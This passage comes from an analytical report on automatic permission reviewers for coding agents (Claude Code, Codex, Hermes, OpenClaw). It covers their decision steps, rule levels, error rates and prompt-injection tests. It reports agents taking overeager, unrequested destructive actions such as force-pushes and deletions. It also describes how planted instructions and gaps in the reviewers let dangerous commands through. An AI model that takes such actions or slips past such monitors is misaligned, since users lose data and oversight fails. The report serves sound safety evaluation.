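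Products usually use rough proxies for whether an action can be undone, such as the file's location. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, since the user can review those edits through version control. Its "acceptEdits" mode also runs `rm`, `mv` and several other file commands there without asking. But version control can restore only what it has recorded, so if the agent deletes a new file that the user never committed, the file is lost even though it was inside the project.

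The text of a command may not reveal the damage either. `git reset --hard` discards any uncommitted changes to tracked files, but there may be none. `git push` may send code to a team's private repository or to a public one. Anthropic now gives its classifier the state of the repository before destructive git commands, and has it check whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination. Fixed rules could make the same checks, but someone would have to write one for every kind of command.

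Fixed rules are useful mainly because they are predictable. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* (copy of 21 September 2026), an "ask" rule for `git push *` prompts the user every time, and the classifier can't override it. A limit stated only in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", is weaker because Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long conversation.

Many developers want rules like these. Wu and colleagues found that 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 63% already required approval or a warning before risky actions.

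### How Claude Code's classifier decides

If Ana's agent proposes `rm -r ~/old-project` in auto mode, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It applies the deny, "ask" and narrow allow rules, as described earlier.
2. If no rule settles the matter, it sends the classifier Ana's messages and the agent's tool calls, along with any project instructions in a file called `CLAUDE.md`. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the output of its tools.
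3. The classifier's first stage gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it doesn't object, the command runs.
4. If it objects, a second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage also objects, Claude Code blocks the command and gives the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.

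Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for its own command, for example by claiming that Ana has already agreed. It also withholds tool output, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. The classifier performed worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when it received both.

Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who can manipulate an agent can manipulate the model guarding it in the same way. This classifier partly answers that objection, because the attacker's text doesn't normally reach it directly. But useful evidence may not reach it either. If the agent found `~/old-project` in a folder listing, the classifier receives the command containing that name but not the listing that explains the choice.

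The classifier's rules have four levels. Hard denials, such as the one against sending code or secrets outside, apply whatever the user says. To get past one, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Soft denials cover destructive actions such as a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. A written exception or an explicit request can lift a soft denial. The request has to be specific, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push and "clean up the repo" doesn't. By the same logic, "tidy my disk" shouldn't authorise deleting `~/old-project`, but a request that names the folder should.

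Owners can add to these rules in plain language, but if they leave the entry `"$defaults"` out of a list, their own rules replace the built-in ones. Leaving it out of the list of hard denials removes the protection against sending data outside.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

### Other automatic reviewers

**Codex.** When an action needs access beyond the agent's sandbox, Codex sends the request to a second agent instead of the user. This reviewer sees a shortened transcript and the exact action. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it normally also sees tool output and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts with read-only checks. This gives it more evidence about why the agent chose `~/old-project`, but also exposes it more to planted text.

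After a denial, Codex tells the agent to continue only with a materially safer alternative, or to stop and ask the user. In the May copy, Codex ends a turn after three denials in a row or ten denials in the turn's last 50 reviews.

In Hermes's "smart" mode, described earlier, the model checks only commands that match a list of dangerous patterns. Nous Research gives the example of `python -c "print('hello')"`, which matches because it runs code typed into the command. The model can approve that command for one run.

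OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, in a copy of 31 May 2026, introduced an optional "auto" mode. Commands on the allowlist run directly. A reviewing model receives every other command, along with its arguments and directory, the names of environment variables, the machine it would run on, and an automatic analysis of its structure. None of this shows whether Ana asked for the deletion, so the reviewer should probably pass the request to her.

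The reviewer may approve a low-risk command for a single run. Everything else goes to a person, including commands the reviewer finds ambiguous, commands that contain instructions to the reviewer, and commands whose review times out. Some harmless commands skip the reviewer and go straight to a person because of their form. According to OpenClaw (copy of 23 November 2026), `bash -lc 'printf ok'`, which only prints "ok", needs a person's approval because the shell may first run startup files that the reviewer's approval wouldn't cover.

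The four products differ most when the reviewing model is unsure.

| Product | If the model is unsure | If nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | It still has to allow or block | Any block stands |
| Codex, automatic review | It still has to approve or deny | Any denial stands, and repeated denials end the turn |
| Hermes, "smart" mode | The user gets the question | Hermes denies the command, at once in unattended runs by default |
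| OpenClaw, "auto" mode | An approver gets the question | OpenClaw applies the machine's fallback setting |

In Claude Code and Codex, a command that the model only narrowly approves runs without anyone being told. Hermes and OpenClaw refer such a command to a person if the model identifies the decision as uncertain, but they interrupt people more often as a result.

Anthropic has also changed what happens when too many actions are blocked in a `claude -p` run. In March the process ended, but under the newer behaviour described earlier, the action is blocked and the run continues.

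OpenClaw's fallback now defaults to "deny", but in version 2026.5.7 OpenClaw gave "full" as the machine's default. If an owner turned on "auto" that spring without changing the fallback, OpenClaw may have run uncertain commands when it couldn't reach an approver.

### How often the classifiers are wrong

Anthropic's March figures show what the second stage gains and loses.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
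|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside: attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this because an agent that keeps running into false alarms is hard to use. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would reach 20 mistaken blocks only after about 5,000 reviewed calls.

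The 17% comes from 52 actions, about nine of which got through. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase), the classifier counted this as consent to a force-push. The user could have clarified what they had agreed to by answering one question. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

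By August, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had also tested the classifier for Anthropic. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the new attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught.

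The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and unseen attacks combined. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence, since Anthropic could tune the classifier to the shared ones. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic attacks that use planted instructions to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for planted-instruction attacks was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to deny.

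The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues measured this on requests that users had approved, and they treat a high rate as evidence that the reviewer rarely gets in the way. But users also approve dangerous commands, so some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct and some of its approvals may have repeated a user's mistake.

In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three, so people got three questions instead of the 720 they would have gotten in manual mode.

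Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products with 72 scenarios in which a web page or other source contained planted instructions. Each scenario ran ten times.

| | No permission checks | Automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% of attacks succeeded, on average | None succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% succeeded | 5.83% succeeded |

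The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without a classifier, so this test gives little evidence of how much auto mode added. For Codex, automatic review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, and the test doesn't cover it.

*Security*, the Hermes page, and *Safer Than YOLO* give no error rates, so they can't be used to compare the Hermes and OpenClaw reviewers with these.

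### Do fewer sessions end in harm?

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained an unrequested action that scored at least 7 on the harm scale. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every level of severity.

These percentages cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged as suspicious. Those sessions should contain far more harm than ordinary ones, so the percentages don't measure how common such harm is overall.

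The selection alone could produce the gap. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, including 63 with serious unrequested harm, all of which get flagged. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful ones make up 6.3% of those flagged. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode users run longer and more unusual jobs, the harmful ones make up only 2.4%. Auto mode would then look more than twice as safe even though both modes had the same rate of harm.

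Differences in how sessions are flagged in each mode could also hide part of a real advantage. To find out, Anthropic would have to grade a random sample of all sessions, or at least publish how many sessions each mode had and how many of them were flagged. Even then, users chose their own mode, so the results could partly reflect differences between users.

### Passing a blocked command to a person

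If a classifier blocks a command and the harness then asks a person, the person can undo the block. In Anthropic's tester study, people approved 85% (800 of 937) of the dangerous commands that the classifier had blocked.

If a harness had passed every one of those blocks to the testers, it would have stopped only the 137 commands that both the classifier and the testers refused, or 13% of all 1,053. That is slightly fewer than the testers refused without a classifier, because the harness would not have asked them about six commands that they refused and the classifier allowed. If the harness had enforced the blocks without asking, it would have stopped 89%.

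However, the testers saw no warning that a classifier had objected. A warning such as "blocked: this deletes files you didn't mention" might have led many more to refuse. They also saw the dangerous command among many routine prompts, whereas someone in auto mode sees few prompts and has more reason to notice one. The study therefore shows what could happen if a product showed blocked commands to inattentive people as ordinary prompts. Researchers could measure the effect of a warning by showing the classifier's reason to half the testers.

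A person who receives mostly false alarms might soon start approving requests without reading them. At the error rates from March, if the classifier reviewed 100,000 actions, of which 100 were dangerous, it would block 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. A person who received all the blocks would be right to approve about five out of six.

Claude Code reduces this problem by letting the agent look for another way first, so a person mainly sees cases where the agent is blocked repeatedly. Codex makes a denial harder to undo. The user has to type `/approve`, pick the denied action from a list, and allow it for one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again and takes the user's approval into account, but can still deny it if the reviewer's policy forbids users to override that kind of denial. An inattentive user is much less likely to do all this by accident than to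 press "yes" at a prompt.

### Changes that people should still review

Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, because it replaces that person's judgement with a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes.

One reason to keep a person approving commands is the damage a mistake could do. A classifier that misses one dangerous action in six may be good enough for a project the user can restore from version control in a minute, but that miss rate is hard to accept when a mistake would delete customers' data.

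People also have information that the classifier lacks. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were about what the user had agreed to, and Wang and colleagues argue that better models won't remove such errors when the request never contained the necessary facts. For example, Ana knows whether she meant "clean up the server" to include last year's invoices, but the classifier can only infer it from what she wrote.

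Some heavy users of auto mode already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, returns to manual review before the agent sends comments on other people's code. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers, so their stories don't show how common the practice is.

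Asking a person about a high-stakes change helps only if that person reads the request. In the tester study, people refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so keeping the number of prompts low isn't enough. The user also needs to know why this command is different and have time to check what it would affect. An "ask" rule for every `git push` could give someone who pushes 40 times a day 40 more prompts to click through. A rule limited to the production repository might produce one question a week, and the user could spend ten minutes on it.
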